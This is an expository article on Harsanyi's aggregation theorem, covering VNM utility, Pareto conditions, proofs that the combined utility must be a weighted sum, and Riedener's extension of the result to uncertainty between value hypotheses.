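# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and why combined utility functions must be linear

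## What problem was Harsanyi trying to solve?

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics and moral philosophy about how to combine the preferences of several parties into one. The economist John Harsanyi (1920–2000), who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on game theory, published it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His parties were the members of a society, and the combined preference is a ranking that takes all of them into account. Roughly, the theorem states that if the parties and the combined preference all meet the usual standards of rational choice under risk, and the combined preference is indifferent between two options whenever every party is, then the combined preference must follow a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. "Utility" is a technical term here, and much of the later dispute over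 the theorem is about what the term means.

### Adding up welfare before 1955

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves explains that textbook utilitarianism combines a view of what well-being is (pleasure, for the classical authors), the view that people ought to do whatever brings about the most good, and the claim that the overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. The classical utilitarians gave almost no argument for the last claim. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to "Sum up the numbers expressive of the degrees of good tendency" for each person an act benefits, to do the same for each person it harms, and to take the balance, but Greaves finds no attempt in Bentham to justify summing in particular. John Stuart Mill wrote little more than that, since everyone's own happiness is good for them, the happiness of all must be good for all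 taken together. Henry Sidgwick and, much later, Richard Hare argued for utilitarianism at length, but according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, they too took the summing for granted.

Bentham gives no reason for choosing the plain sum over other rules, and the choice matters because they give different answers. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people have five units of well-being each with one in which the first has ten and the second has none. Both sums are ten, so the outcomes tie. Adding square roots instead gives about 4.5 for the equal outcome and 3.2 for the unequal one, and multiplying gives 25 and 0, so the equal outcome is better under either rule. All three rules treat the two people alike, and none counts a gain to anybody as a loss.

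Economists had meanwhile made the question look even more open. In 1938 Abram Bergson proposed that ethical judgments about society take the form of a function W(u₁, …, uₙ) of the utilities of its n members. He required little more than that W increase whenever one member's utility increases and the others' stay the same. Arrow (2001) recounts in *John C. Harsanyi* that Bergson thought his function made sense even if utilities were ordinal, meaning that they record the order of a person's preferences but not their strength, and even if nobody could compare one person's utility with another's. A sum satisfies Bergson's condition, but so do a sum of square roots and infinitely many other formulas.

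None of this involved chance. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that the classical theorems of welfare economics assume that everyone knows, and agrees on, what they are trading. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, the founding result of collective choice theory, likewise deals with cases where nobody doubts what the alternatives are. Harsanyi found the tool he needed in the theory of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had set out in the 1940s in their book on games.

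### Lotteries and the numbers that come out of them

In this theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Most real choices are between lotteries. For example, if rain and sunshine are equally likely, leaving home without an umbrella is a lottery with a 50% chance of getting wet and a 50% chance of staying dry. Taking the umbrella is also a lottery, with a 100% chance of staying dry.

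Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to use a person's preferences among lotteries to assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the method with fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, with strawberries somewhere in between. The banana gets a utility of 1 and the coconut 0. Ann then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with some probability and a coconut otherwise. She takes the gamble if the chance of a banana is very high, and the strawberry if it is very low. If she is indifferent when the chance is 70%, the strawberry's utility for her is 0.7. If she were indifferent at 10% instead, its utility would be 0.1, much closer to the coconut's.

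We can use these numbers to work out the utility of other gambles. Suppose the same procedure gives an apple a utility of 0.4, and consider a coin toss between a strawberry and an apple. Ann is indifferent between the strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana, and between the apple and a 40% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise, in both cases). If we replace each fruit with its equivalent gamble, the coin toss gives a banana with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55, and a coconut otherwise. So the coin toss has a utility of 0.55, which is also its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Numbers that work like this for every lottery are called von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities. They can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If Ann is indifferent between a sure banana and an even chance of grapes or a coconut, grapes have a utility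 of 2.

The method works only for someone whose preferences are coherent, as defined by four axioms. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, Ann prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds one lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third. Continuity means that if she prefers a first lottery to a second and the second to a third, she prefers some mixture of the first and third to the second, and prefers the second to some other mixture of them. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two she prefers.

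Completeness and transitivity put all lotteries into a single order. Continuity guarantees that a tipping point such as 70% exists, because it rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Independence allows the substitution in the coin-toss calculation. If Ann prefers strawberries to apples, she must also prefer a coin toss between a strawberry and a coconut to a coin toss between an apple and a coconut, because the coconut half is the same either way. Most rival theories of choice under risk drop or weaken this seemingly harmless requirement, and some of the best-known objections to Harsanyi attack it.

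Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some VNM utility function. The function summarizes that person's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not suppose that people have these numbers in their heads, and whether the function also measures happiness or well-being is a separate question.

### Why two people's numbers do not simply add

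The choice of 0 for the coconut and 1 for the banana was arbitrary. Using 32 and 212 would have worked equally well, just as temperature can be measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius. In general, if u is a VNM utility function for some party, so is a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, because both functions rank all lotteries the same way. A party's preferences among lotteries therefore determine its utility function except for the choice of zero and unit.

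This is harmless for Ann alone, but it causes a problem when we add her utilities to Bob's. Bob also likes bananas best and coconuts least, and on a scale from 0 to 1 his utility for a strawberry is 0.6. There is one strawberry, and whoever doesn't get it gets a coconut. The two utilities add up to 0.7 if Ann gets the strawberry and 0.6 if Bob does, so the sum is higher if Ann gets it. If we instead write Bob's utilities on a scale from 0 to 10, his utility for a strawberry is 6 and the totals are 0.7 and 6. The sum is now higher if Bob gets the strawberry, though neither of them has changed their mind about any fruit or any gamble.

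Moving Bob's zero would not have mattered, because adding 100 to all his numbers adds 100 to both totals and leaves their order unchanged. The problem is the unit. Before anyone can add the two sets of numbers, someone has to decide how much one unit on Bob's scale counts against one unit on Ann's, and that can't be settled by facts about what each of them prefers. Giving everybody a scale from 0 to 1 is also a decision about this, because it gives a person who hardly cares about the outcome the same range as a person whose life depends on it.

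### Concave and linear utility

The shape of a VNM utility function also describes how a party feels about gambling with a resource such as money. A party has linear utility in the resource if each further unit raises its utility by the same amount, and concave utility if each further unit raises it by less than the one before. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli used a concave function to explain why sensible people decline gambles that are fair in money terms.

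Suppose a party holds 100 units and is offered a double-or-nothing bet on all of them at even odds. If its utility is linear, it is indifferent, because half of 200 is 100. If its utility is instead the square root of what it has, keeping the 100 units gives it a utility of 10. The bet gives it an even chance of √200, about 14.1, or 0, which is an expected utility of about 7.1, so it declines. It values the bet the same as 50 units for certain, and would need about a 71% chance of winning to accept. Any other strictly concave function leads to the same refusal, because the 100 units the party might lose are worth more to it than the 100 it might win.

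All of this fits the four axioms, which don't restrict how utility varies with money or anything else. Expected utility is always linear in the *probabilities*, but a party's utility may or may not be linear in the resource. The theorem is about a third kind of linearity, in which the combined utility (the utility function behind the combined preference) is linear in the parties' utilities. Each party can still be as cautious with money as it likes.

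### What Harsanyi did with chance

Harsanyi began writing on the subject in response to an article by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, which he read while studying economics in Sydney after fleeing Hungary in 1950. They used VNM utility to explain why people take risks, and added in passing that such utilities had no place in welfare economics or ethics. Harsanyi recalled in a 1996 interview with d'Aspremont and Hammond (2021), published as *John C. Harsanyi*, that he wrote a rejoinder of about two pages. It appeared as *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), and he followed it with a longer paper in 1955.

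Harsanyi's central observation in the 1955 paper was that societies, like individuals, choose between lotteries. A government that adopts a tax or builds a dam does not know exactly what will result. Harsanyi argued that if rationality under risk means obeying the VNM axioms, then judgments about what is best for society should obey them too. If these judgments must also respect the preferences of society's members, the only functions left of those Bergson had allowed are weighted sums of the members' utilities. Harsanyi thus used a theory of choice under risk to supply the argument for adding utilities that Bentham had left out. Arrow called the two papers "startlingly original".

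The 1953 note contains a different argument, now known as the impartial-observer theorem. In it, a rational person chooses for society with an equal chance of becoming any one of its members and having that member's tastes. This person faces a lottery over whose life to lead, and the lottery's expected utility is the average of the members' utilities. The aggregation theorem involves no such person and places its conditions directly on the combined preference.

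William Vickrey had published the observer idea in 1945, but so briefly that it was easy to overlook, as Arrow admits he did. It is the more vivid of the two arguments, but also the more open to objection. Mongin and Pivato review the difficulties. The observer has to turn complete ignorance into equal probabilities, a step philosophers have long disputed. John Rawls, whose "veil of ignorance" closely resembles Harsanyi's device, rejected both that step and the use of expected utility. He concluded that people behind the veil would choose whatever makes the worst-off position as good as possible. The observer must also set aside all personal preferences and adopt someone else's, which makes it hard to say who is judging. Even an observer who does this still has some attitude to risk, so two equally impartial observers could disagree.

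In a later passage that Mongin (1994) quotes, Harsanyi conceded that we learn less about the nature of morality from the aggregation theorem than from the observer argument, but he claimed that the theorem had the advantage of "much weaker - almost trivial - philosophical assumptions". His critics have not found these assumptions trivial, but they concern only preferences and lotteries. The theorem does not require a thought experiment about waking up as someone else, so it applies in cases where the observer argument does not.

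Nothing in those assumptions requires the parties to be people. They could instead be the competing views of what is good that one person takes seriously. Someone may think it likely that happiness is all that matters, but give some credence to the view that knowledge matters for its own sake. The two views rank the same lotteries differently, and the person has only one decision to make. Harsanyi drew a parallel with uncertainty in a 1955 passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote. He said that a rational person must act as if every hypothesis had a numerical probability, and that a rational and impartial person must similarly act as if one individual's utility could be measured against another's. He was comparing weighing hypotheses with weighing people. If the hypotheses are themselves accounts of what is good, each with its own utility function, must an agent who is uncertain between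 them also choose by a weighted sum?

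## What does the theorem say, and why must the combination be a weighted sum?

Harsanyi's theorem concerns utility functions and lotteries and doesn't depend on what the parties are. We can therefore state and prove it once for both people and value hypotheses, then check whether a particular set of parties meets its conditions.

Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes and n parties, and that:

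- Each party's preferences among lotteries satisfy the four VNM axioms. Write uᵢ for a VNM utility function of party i.
- The combined preference satisfies the same axioms. Write U for one of its VNM utility functions.
- Pareto indifference holds, meaning that if every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the combined preference.

Then there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ and c such that, for every outcome x,

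U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c.

The numbers w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The constant c doesn't affect any choice, because it adds the same amount to every outcome. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not how to choose them.

The converse is also true and much easier to see. If U has this form and two lotteries give each party the same expected utility, then the lotteries also have the same expected U, so Pareto indifference holds. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, proves the equivalence for any set of outcomes, finite or infinite, as long as each lottery involves only finitely many of them.

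With a single party, the theorem implies the familiar result that the party's preferences determine its VNM utility function except for the zero and the unit (Hänni 2023, *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*). The combined preference must in this case match the party's preferences (a positive weight), reverse them (a negative weight), or be indifferent between all lotteries (a weight of zero).

### An example with four outcomes

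Suppose two parties face four outcomes, with party 1's utility listed first: A (1, 0), B (0, 1), M (0.4, 0.4) and D (0, 0). A is best for party 1 and worst for party 2, and B is the reverse. M is in between for both, and D is worst for both.

Suppose the combined preference treats the parties alike, and we set its scale so that U(A) = U(B) = 1 and U(D) = 0. These choices seem to leave U(M) open. Someone who values middle ground might want U(M) to be 1.2, so that M beats both A and B, and someone who doesn't might accept 0.5.

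Only one value of U(M) is possible. Consider a lottery L with a 40% chance of A, a 40% chance of B and a 20% chance of D. Party 1's expected utility from L is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, and party 2's is also 0.4. Each party also gets 0.4 from M, so both are indifferent between L and M, and the combined preference must be indifferent too. The expected combined utility of L is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so U(M) must be 0.8, the sum of the parties' utilities with both weights equal to 1.

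The argument does not depend on treating the parties alike. If U(A) = a, U(B) = b and U(D) = d, the same lottery gives U(M) = 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.2d, which is again a weighted sum, with weights a − d and b − d and constant d. If the combined utility were instead the sum of the square roots of the parties' utilities, U(M) would be about 1.26, and the combined preference would rank M above L even though both parties are indifferent between them.

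### The general proof

The example relied on a lottery that happened to match M for both parties. The general proof shows that such matches, wherever they exist, are enough to make U a weighted sum. The version below follows Hänni's adaptation of a proof by Peter Hammond.

We can write each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. In the order A, B, M, D, party 1's list is (1, 0, 0.4, 0) and party 2's is (0, 1, 0.4, 0). We can also write a lottery as a list of probabilities in the same order. We define the product of two lists as the sum of the products of their matching entries. Party i's expected utility is then the product of the lottery and uᵢ.

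1. *Any list of numbers that sums to zero is a scaled difference of two lotteries.* Take such a list d, with at least one entry that isn't zero. Its positive entries add up to some number S, so its negative entries add up to −S. Keep the positive entries, divide them by S and put zeros elsewhere. The result is a lottery p. Do the same with the negative entries, with their signs reversed, to get a lottery q. Then d = S(p − q). In the example, the list (0.4, 0.4, −1, 0.2) sums to zero and S is 1, so p is the lottery L and q is M for certain.

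2. *If such a list has product zero with every uᵢ, it has product zero with U.* If d has product zero with uᵢ, then p and q give party i the same expected utility. If this is true for every party, they are all indifferent between p and q. By Pareto indifference, so is the combined preference. Hence p and q have the same expected U, and d has product zero with U.

3. *So U is a weighted sum of the uᵢ and a constant.* Consider all the lists we can build by adding multiples of u₁, …, uₙ and the constant list (1, 1, …, 1). Let s be the one closest to U, and let r = U − s be the remainder. The shortest line from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle, and in the same way r has product zero with every list we used to build s. One of these is the constant list, so r sums to zero. By step 2, r therefore has product zero with U. But U = s + r, and r has product zero with s, so r also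 has product zero with itself. That product is the sum of the squares of r's entries, which is zero only if every entry is zero. There is no remainder, and U = s.

Step 2 uses expected utility for both the parties and the combined preference. The rule is linear because the combined preference satisfies the independence axiom. If we dropped that axiom for the combined preference but kept it for the parties, Pareto indifference would still imply that the combined preference depends only on the parties' expected utilities, but it could depend on them in any way. For instance, ranking lotteries by the product of the parties' expected utilities would satisfy Pareto indifference.

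### Is this a trick?

A sceptical blog post, *Harsanyi's trick*, reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. Suppose U is some function f of the parties' utilities. We can calculate the combined utility of a lottery by averaging the values of f at the possible outcomes, or by averaging each party's utility first and then applying f to the averages. The two methods can't always agree if f is curved, because a curve bends away from the straight line between any two of its points.

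The post objects that the assumptions look harmless individually but have an enormous joint effect. Its example is a travel agency whose customers care only about how far away a holiday is and how long it lasts. The agency also sells lotteries between holidays, and we define the "remoteness" of a lottery as the average remoteness of the trips in it. By the same reasoning, the value of a holiday must be a weighted sum of remoteness and duration. But we could have measured remoteness in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres, and value can't be linear in both.

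This objection works against the travel agency's theorem but not against Harsanyi's. The holiday case falsely assumes that two lotteries with the same average remoteness and duration are equally good. A traveller can easily prefer a sure trip of 5,000 km to a coin toss between 10,000 km and staying at home. We defined the averages ourselves, and they don't reflect anyone's indifference. In Harsanyi's theorem, the numbers come from the parties' own choices among gambles. Party 1's indifference between M and L is a fact about party 1 that we can't change by measuring differently. The objection still raises a serious question about whether the combined preference must be indifferent between two gambles whenever all the parties are. A critic of the theorem can say no, but then has to explain for whose sake one gamble should be ranked above the other.

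The post favors deriving addition from a theorem that Gerard Debreu published in 1960, which doesn't use lotteries. The theorem's main premise is that if two options are alike in some respects, those respects don't affect how they compare. The conclusion is weaker, since U only has to be a sum of *some* function of each component, such as its square root.

### What each Pareto condition adds

The proof doesn't restrict the signs of the weights, and Pareto indifference alone allows some odd combined preferences. The table shows four of them for the outcomes above.

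| Outcome | u₁ + u₂ | u₁ | u₁ − u₂ | 2 − u₁ − u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| M (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| D (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All four satisfy Pareto indifference, and each gives M the same value as the lottery L. But u₁ gives party 2 no weight, u₁ − u₂ counts party 2's gains as losses, and 2 − u₁ − u₂ counts both parties' gains as losses, so it ranks D highest even though both find it worst.

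Harsanyi used the indifference condition in 1955 and suggested a stronger one in a footnote. John Weymark worked out in 1991 what the alternatives imply, and Pivato condensed the results into a single theorem in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Strong Pareto requires that if every party finds one lottery at least as good as another, the combined preference must rank it at least as high, and that if some party also strictly prefers it, the combined preference must be strict too. Weymark calls the first requirement alone "semistrong Pareto".

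Under semistrong Pareto, we can choose weights that are all zero or positive. This condition rules out u₁ − u₂, which puts B below D even though both parties find B at least as good as D. It allows u₁, but strong Pareto rules u₁ out, because u₁ gives B and D the same value even though party 2 prefers B and party 1 is indifferent. Under strong Pareto, we can choose weights that are all positive.

Hänni proves the claim about semistrong Pareto geometrically. Suppose U is not a sum of the uᵢ with non-negative weights, plus a constant. The lists that can be written as such sums form a cone, and since U lies outside it, a flat surface separates U from the cone. The direction perpendicular to this surface is a list that sums to zero, so by step 1 it amounts to swapping one lottery for another. This swap makes no party worse off but lowers U, which contradicts semistrong Pareto. With strong Pareto,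 a similar argument shows that, for each party, U can be written with non-negative weights where that party's weight is positive. Averaging these sets of weights gives one set in which every weight is positive.

As Hosoya points out, the wording "can choose" matters, because strong Pareto guarantees that at least one set of weights that fits is all positive, but not that every such set is. For example, suppose two parties have the same utility function u, and U = 2u. Strong Pareto holds, and weights of 1 and 1 give this U, but so do weights of 3 and −1.

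### When Pareto indifference has nothing to rule out

Suppose D is not available, so all lotteries are over A, B and M. Let U(A) = U(B) = 1 and U(M) = 1.2. This satisfies Pareto indifference, with both weights equal to −1 and c = 2, as in the last column of the table. Without D, the ranking looks much more reasonable, because it could be mistaken for that of someone who likes M because it gives both parties something.

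It passes because Pareto indifference never applies. With only these three outcomes, no two different lotteries leave both parties indifferent, so any choice of U would pass. Strong Pareto does apply. A coin toss between A and B gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, which both prefer to the 0.4 they get from M, so the combined preference must also favor the coin toss. But the coin toss has an expected U of 1, and M has 1.2, so strong Pareto rules this U out. With U(A) = U(B) = 1, strong Pareto requires U(M) to be below 1, and the weights determine how far below.

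Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a proof that shows when this happens in general. They arrange the parties' utilities in a table with a row for each party, a column for each outcome and an extra row of ones for the constant. If the columns are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, then weights exist for every possible U and Pareto indifference rules out nothing. If a column does depend on the others, every party is indifferent between some two lotteries, one of which involves that column's outcome. In one of their examples, the column for outcome d equals a plus b minus c, so every party is indifferent between a coin toss over a and b and a coin toss over c and d. Pareto indifference then determines U(d) from U(a), U(b) and U(c).

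The proof also gives a way to find the weights. We discard dependent outcomes one at a time until the remaining columns are independent, then find the weights that fit U on those outcomes. The same weights will fit U on the discarded ones. For our four outcomes, we could discard M and find the weights from A, B and D. This method also shows how little Pareto indifference may rule out in a small problem. With ten parties whose utilities vary enough and only eleven outcomes, every VNM combined preference satisfies Pareto indifference, including preferences hostile to the parties. In such a case, we can learn about the combination only from the stronger Pareto conditions.

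### Ann, Bob and two coin tosses

The linear algebra is short, but it doesn't make it obvious why utilities should be added. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk have a proof that does, using the fruit from their account of VNM utility. As before, a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0 for both Ann and Bob, an apple has 0.4 for Ann, and a strawberry has 0.6 for Bob. We want to find x, the combined utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, on a scale where two bananas have a utility of 1 and two coconuts have 0.

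Let v be the combined utility when Ann gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut, and let w be the combined utility when Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a banana. Suppose Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. Ann is indifferent between the apple and a 40% chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise, and Bob gets a coconut either way. This outcome is therefore as good, under the combined preference, as a 40% chance of the outcome worth v and a 60% chance of two coconuts. Since two coconuts have a combined utility of 0, its combined utility is 0.4v. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob have a combined utility of 0.6w.

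Next, we can compare two ways of using a coin. In the first, Ann and Bob win or lose together. On heads, she gets the apple and he gets the strawberry, and on tails, each gets a coconut. In the second, exactly one of them wins. On heads, Ann gets the apple and Bob gets a coconut, and on tails, Bob gets the strawberry and Ann gets a coconut. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the two arrangements, so the combined preference must rank them equally.

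Winning together has an expected combined utility of ½x, since two coconuts are worth nothing. Winning separately has ½ × 0.4v + ½ × 0.6w. These must be equal, and doubling both gives

x = 0.4v + 0.6w.

This is a weighted sum of Ann's utility for her apple and Bob's for his strawberry. The weights v and w measure how much each person's banana counts on the combined scale. The plus sign comes from probability theory. Heads and tails can't both happen, so the overall chance of a good result is the chance of getting it through heads plus the chance of getting it through tails. Pareto indifference then extends this sum from the case where one of them wins to the case where both do.

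The proof also shows that someone who cares about equality has to reject the assumption that the combined preference is indifferent whenever Ann and Bob both are. When Ann and Bob win or lose together, they always end up roughly level, but when they win separately, one of them always ends up with a coconut while the other has something better. If that difference matters in itself, the combined preference shouldn't be indifferent between the two arrangements, even though Ann and Bob are.

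### The gap in Harsanyi's own proof

Peitler and Schlag write that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, say more mildly that he relied on an unstated assumption, "independent prospects". It means that for each party there are two lotteries between which every other party is indifferent but that party is not. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe it roughly as the assumption that we can freely recombine the parties' individual outcomes. Their fruit proof also needs this assumption, since it relies on being able to give Ann and Bob every combination of fruit it uses.

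The independent prospects condition fails if we add a third party to the example whose utility is always the average of the other two, so that u₃ is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.4 for M and 0 for D. No pair of lotteries can differ in expected utility for party 3 alone, because party 3's expected utility changes only if party 1's or party 2's does. The theorem still holds, but the weights are no longer unique. The combined utility u₁ + u₂ equals both 2u₃ and ½u₁ + ½u₂ + u₃, so party 3's weight could be 0, 2 or 1. In Pivato's version of the theorem, the weights are unique up to a common factor when independent prospects holds.

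Michael Resnik pointed out the gap in 1983 in "A Restriction on a Theorem of Harsanyi", but the theorem needed no restriction. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 had already shown that the extra assumption was unnecessary. More proofs without it soon followed, including Fishburn's in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1984), Border's in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985), Stephen Selinger's in 1986, and Thierry Coulhon and Philippe Mongin's in 1989. Border's 1985 proof uses a separating surface, much as Hänni does for the signs of the weights. Harsanyi did not make the assumption explicit until 1992.

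Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption unobjectionable in ethics, because an ethical theory can cover any logically possible situation, including one where Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut. The assumption is plausible for people but less so for value hypotheses, because they all apply to the same outcome and don't each receive a separate good. Two hypotheses may overlap so much that no lottery makes a difference under only one of them. The linear-algebra proof still applies in such cases because it doesn't use the assumption.

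### What if unanimity holds only roughly?

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that a tiny breach of Pareto indifference does not make every aggregation rule possible. If it did, the theorem would matter little in practice, because few real decision-makers respect every unanimous judgment perfectly.

Nascimento relaxes Pareto indifference by a tolerance ε. If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, their expected combined utilities may differ by at most ε. This condition holds exactly when some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant c, is within ε/2 of U for every lottery. If U minus the weighted sum varies by at most ε across lotteries, setting c to the midpoint of that range leaves an error of at most ε/2.

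For example, suppose U(M) is 0.9 instead of 0.8, with U(A) = U(B) = 1 and U(D) = 0 as before. The lottery L is still worth 0.8, and both parties are still indifferent between L and M, so the breach is 0.1. By the theorem, some weighted sum must be within 0.05 of U everywhere. One such sum is u₁ + u₂ + 0.05, which equals 1.05 for A and B, 0.85 for M and 0.05 for D, and so differs from U by exactly 0.05 at every outcome.

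M beats both A and B on this scale only if U(M) is more than 1, which requires a tolerance of more than 0.2. That is more than a fifth of the distance between the best and worst outcomes, which is hard to call a small departure from Pareto indifference.

We can also express the tolerance in terms of choices. We pick two reference outcomes, a good one, A, and a bad one, D. With ε = 0.1, we replace a 1-in-11 share of L with A and a 1-in-11 share of M with D. If the mixture containing L is then at least as good as the mixture containing M, the preference for M was within the tolerance. In the example, the changes are just enough, because both mixtures have an expected utility of 9/11. We need the reference outcomes because ε depends on the scale of U. Multiplying U by ten multiplies the breach by ten. Changing the units of the parties' utilities has no effect, since the weights adjust to compensate.

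The result is uninformative when the tolerance is as large as the whole range of U, because a constant is then as good an approximation as any. Nascimento illustrates this with a case adapted from Weymark, in which two parties have exactly opposite preferences. Party 1 gets 1 from outcome X and 0 from Y and Z, while party 2 gets 0 from X and 1 from Y and Z, so both are indifferent between Y and Z. If U is 0 for X, 0.9 for Y and 1 for Z, the breach is 0.1, and a weighted sum that assigns 0.95 to both Y and Z is close to U everywhere. If U(Y) is 0 instead, the breach is 1, the full range of U. The best weighted sum is then off by up to 0.5, and so is a constant of 0.5.

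Similar results hold for the stronger conditions. If U falls short of semistrong Pareto by at most ε, it is within ε/2 of a sum with non-negative weights. With finitely many outcomes, the distance to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest breach. Relaxing strong Pareto in the same way keeps U close to a sum with positive weights when there are finitely many outcomes, but it doesn't prevent a party from counting for almost nothing. For example, a combined preference that copies party 1 satisfies the relaxed condition for every ε above zero, because a sum that gives party 2 a tiny positive weight is close enough.

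Nascimento relaxes only the Pareto conditions and assumes that the parties and the combined preference satisfy the VNM axioms exactly. For cases where independence also fails, he points to a 2020 result by David McCarthy and colleagues. Under certain smoothness conditions, the combined ranking still resembles a weighted sum locally, much as a smooth curve looks straight from close up. The weights can change between regions, so the combination may be far from linear over larger distances.

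## Does the theorem apply to one agent unsure which values are right?

We can apply the theorem to a single agent by replacing each person with a value hypothesis, which is a candidate account of what is good. The agent's credence in a hypothesis is the agent's probability that it is right. The combined preference becomes the agent's ranking of lotteries. Pareto indifference then requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever they are equally good according to every hypothesis in which the agent has positive credence.

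Stefan Riedener's *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (2015) gives a simple case. Red has one pill and can use it to relieve either Blue's mild pain or an animal's much worse pain, but doesn't know whether animal welfare matters morally. Suppose Red has 70% credence that only human welfare matters and 30% credence that pain matters equally whoever feels it. Relieving Blue is worth 1 under both hypotheses. Relieving the animal is worth 0 if only human welfare matters and 5 if pain matters equally.

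If Red and both hypotheses satisfy the VNM axioms, and Red respects Pareto indifference, the same proof shows that Red's utility is a weighted sum of the two hypotheses' utilities. But nothing in Harsanyi's theorem connects the weights to Red's credences. The theorem applies to one ranking at a time, so Red could weight the hypotheses equally when the credences are 70% and 30%, and still weight them equally after becoming 99% sure that animals don't matter. This is a serious gap when the theorem is applied to hypotheses, though not when it is applied to people, who don't have probabilities attached.

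### Riedener's theorem

Riedener closes the gap by enlarging the set of lotteries. His lotteries assign probabilities to pairs of a hypothesis and an outcome, such as "animals matter, and Blue gets the pill". Some are strange, such as one that relieves Blue if only humans matter and the animal otherwise. That would require something like a button built by a demon who knows the moral truth. Others differ from each other in how likely the hypotheses are, and nobody ever chooses between those. Riedener replies that such comparisons still make sense. For example, relieving the animal seems better if its pain certainly matters than if it certainly doesn't.

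The theorem has three premises:

- Each hypothesis ranks ordinary lotteries over outcomes in accordance with the VNM axioms.
- The agent's ranking of the enlarged set of lotteries also satisfies the axioms.
- Strong Pareto holds between any two options with the same credences, with the hypotheses that have positive credence as the parties.

It follows that the agent maximises expected value across both hypotheses and outcomes. For an ordinary action, whose possible outcomes are equally likely whichever hypothesis is right, the score is

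Σ pᵢ · sᵢ · E[uᵢ],

where pᵢ is the credence in hypothesis i, E[uᵢ] is the action's expected utility under that hypothesis, and sᵢ is a positive number that converts uᵢ to a common scale.

The scales sᵢ stay the same when the credences change, so each hypothesis's weight is proportional to its credence. This comes from applying independence to mixtures of hypotheses. For example, taking an action when credence is split evenly between two hypotheses amounts to an even mixture of taking it when certain of the first and taking it when certain of the second, so its utility must be the average of its utilities in those two cases.

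Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, presents a theorem both as an argument for maximising expected moral value and as an account of what it means to compare value across hypotheses. The mathematics relies on a 1980 result by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler about utilities that depend on the state of the world, as the value of a hike depends on the weather. Riedener notes the similarity to Harsanyi's theorem and says he chose Karni and Schmeidler's result mainly because it has more extensions.

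The theorem excludes several rules that look reasonable, including My Favourite Theory, which says to follow whichever hypothesis has the highest credence. If the favourite ranks two options equally and another hypothesis ranks one of them higher, this rule still ranks them equally, which violates the Pareto condition. Letting the other hypotheses break ties fixes this but violates continuity, because the slightest chance of a gain under the favourite then outweighs any gain under the others.

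The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes other problems with the rule. Its advice depends on how finely we divide hypotheses. If a view with 60% credence splits into two variants with 30% each, a rival with 40% becomes the favourite. The weighted sum hardly changes, because the variants' credences still add up to 60% and their utilities are nearly the same. Johan Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory in 2014 but gave it up in 2022, because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than another available series, under every hypothesis the agent takes seriously.

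Riedener's theorem also rules out caution about which hypothesis is right. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two hypotheses. Outcome x is worth 0 under the first and 31 under the second, while outcome y is worth 30 under the first and 0 under the second. A cautious agent might take the square root of each hypothesis's expected value before averaging. This gives about 2.8 for x, 2.7 for y and 3.9 for a coin toss between them. The agent then prefers x to y but prefers the coin toss to x, which violates independence.

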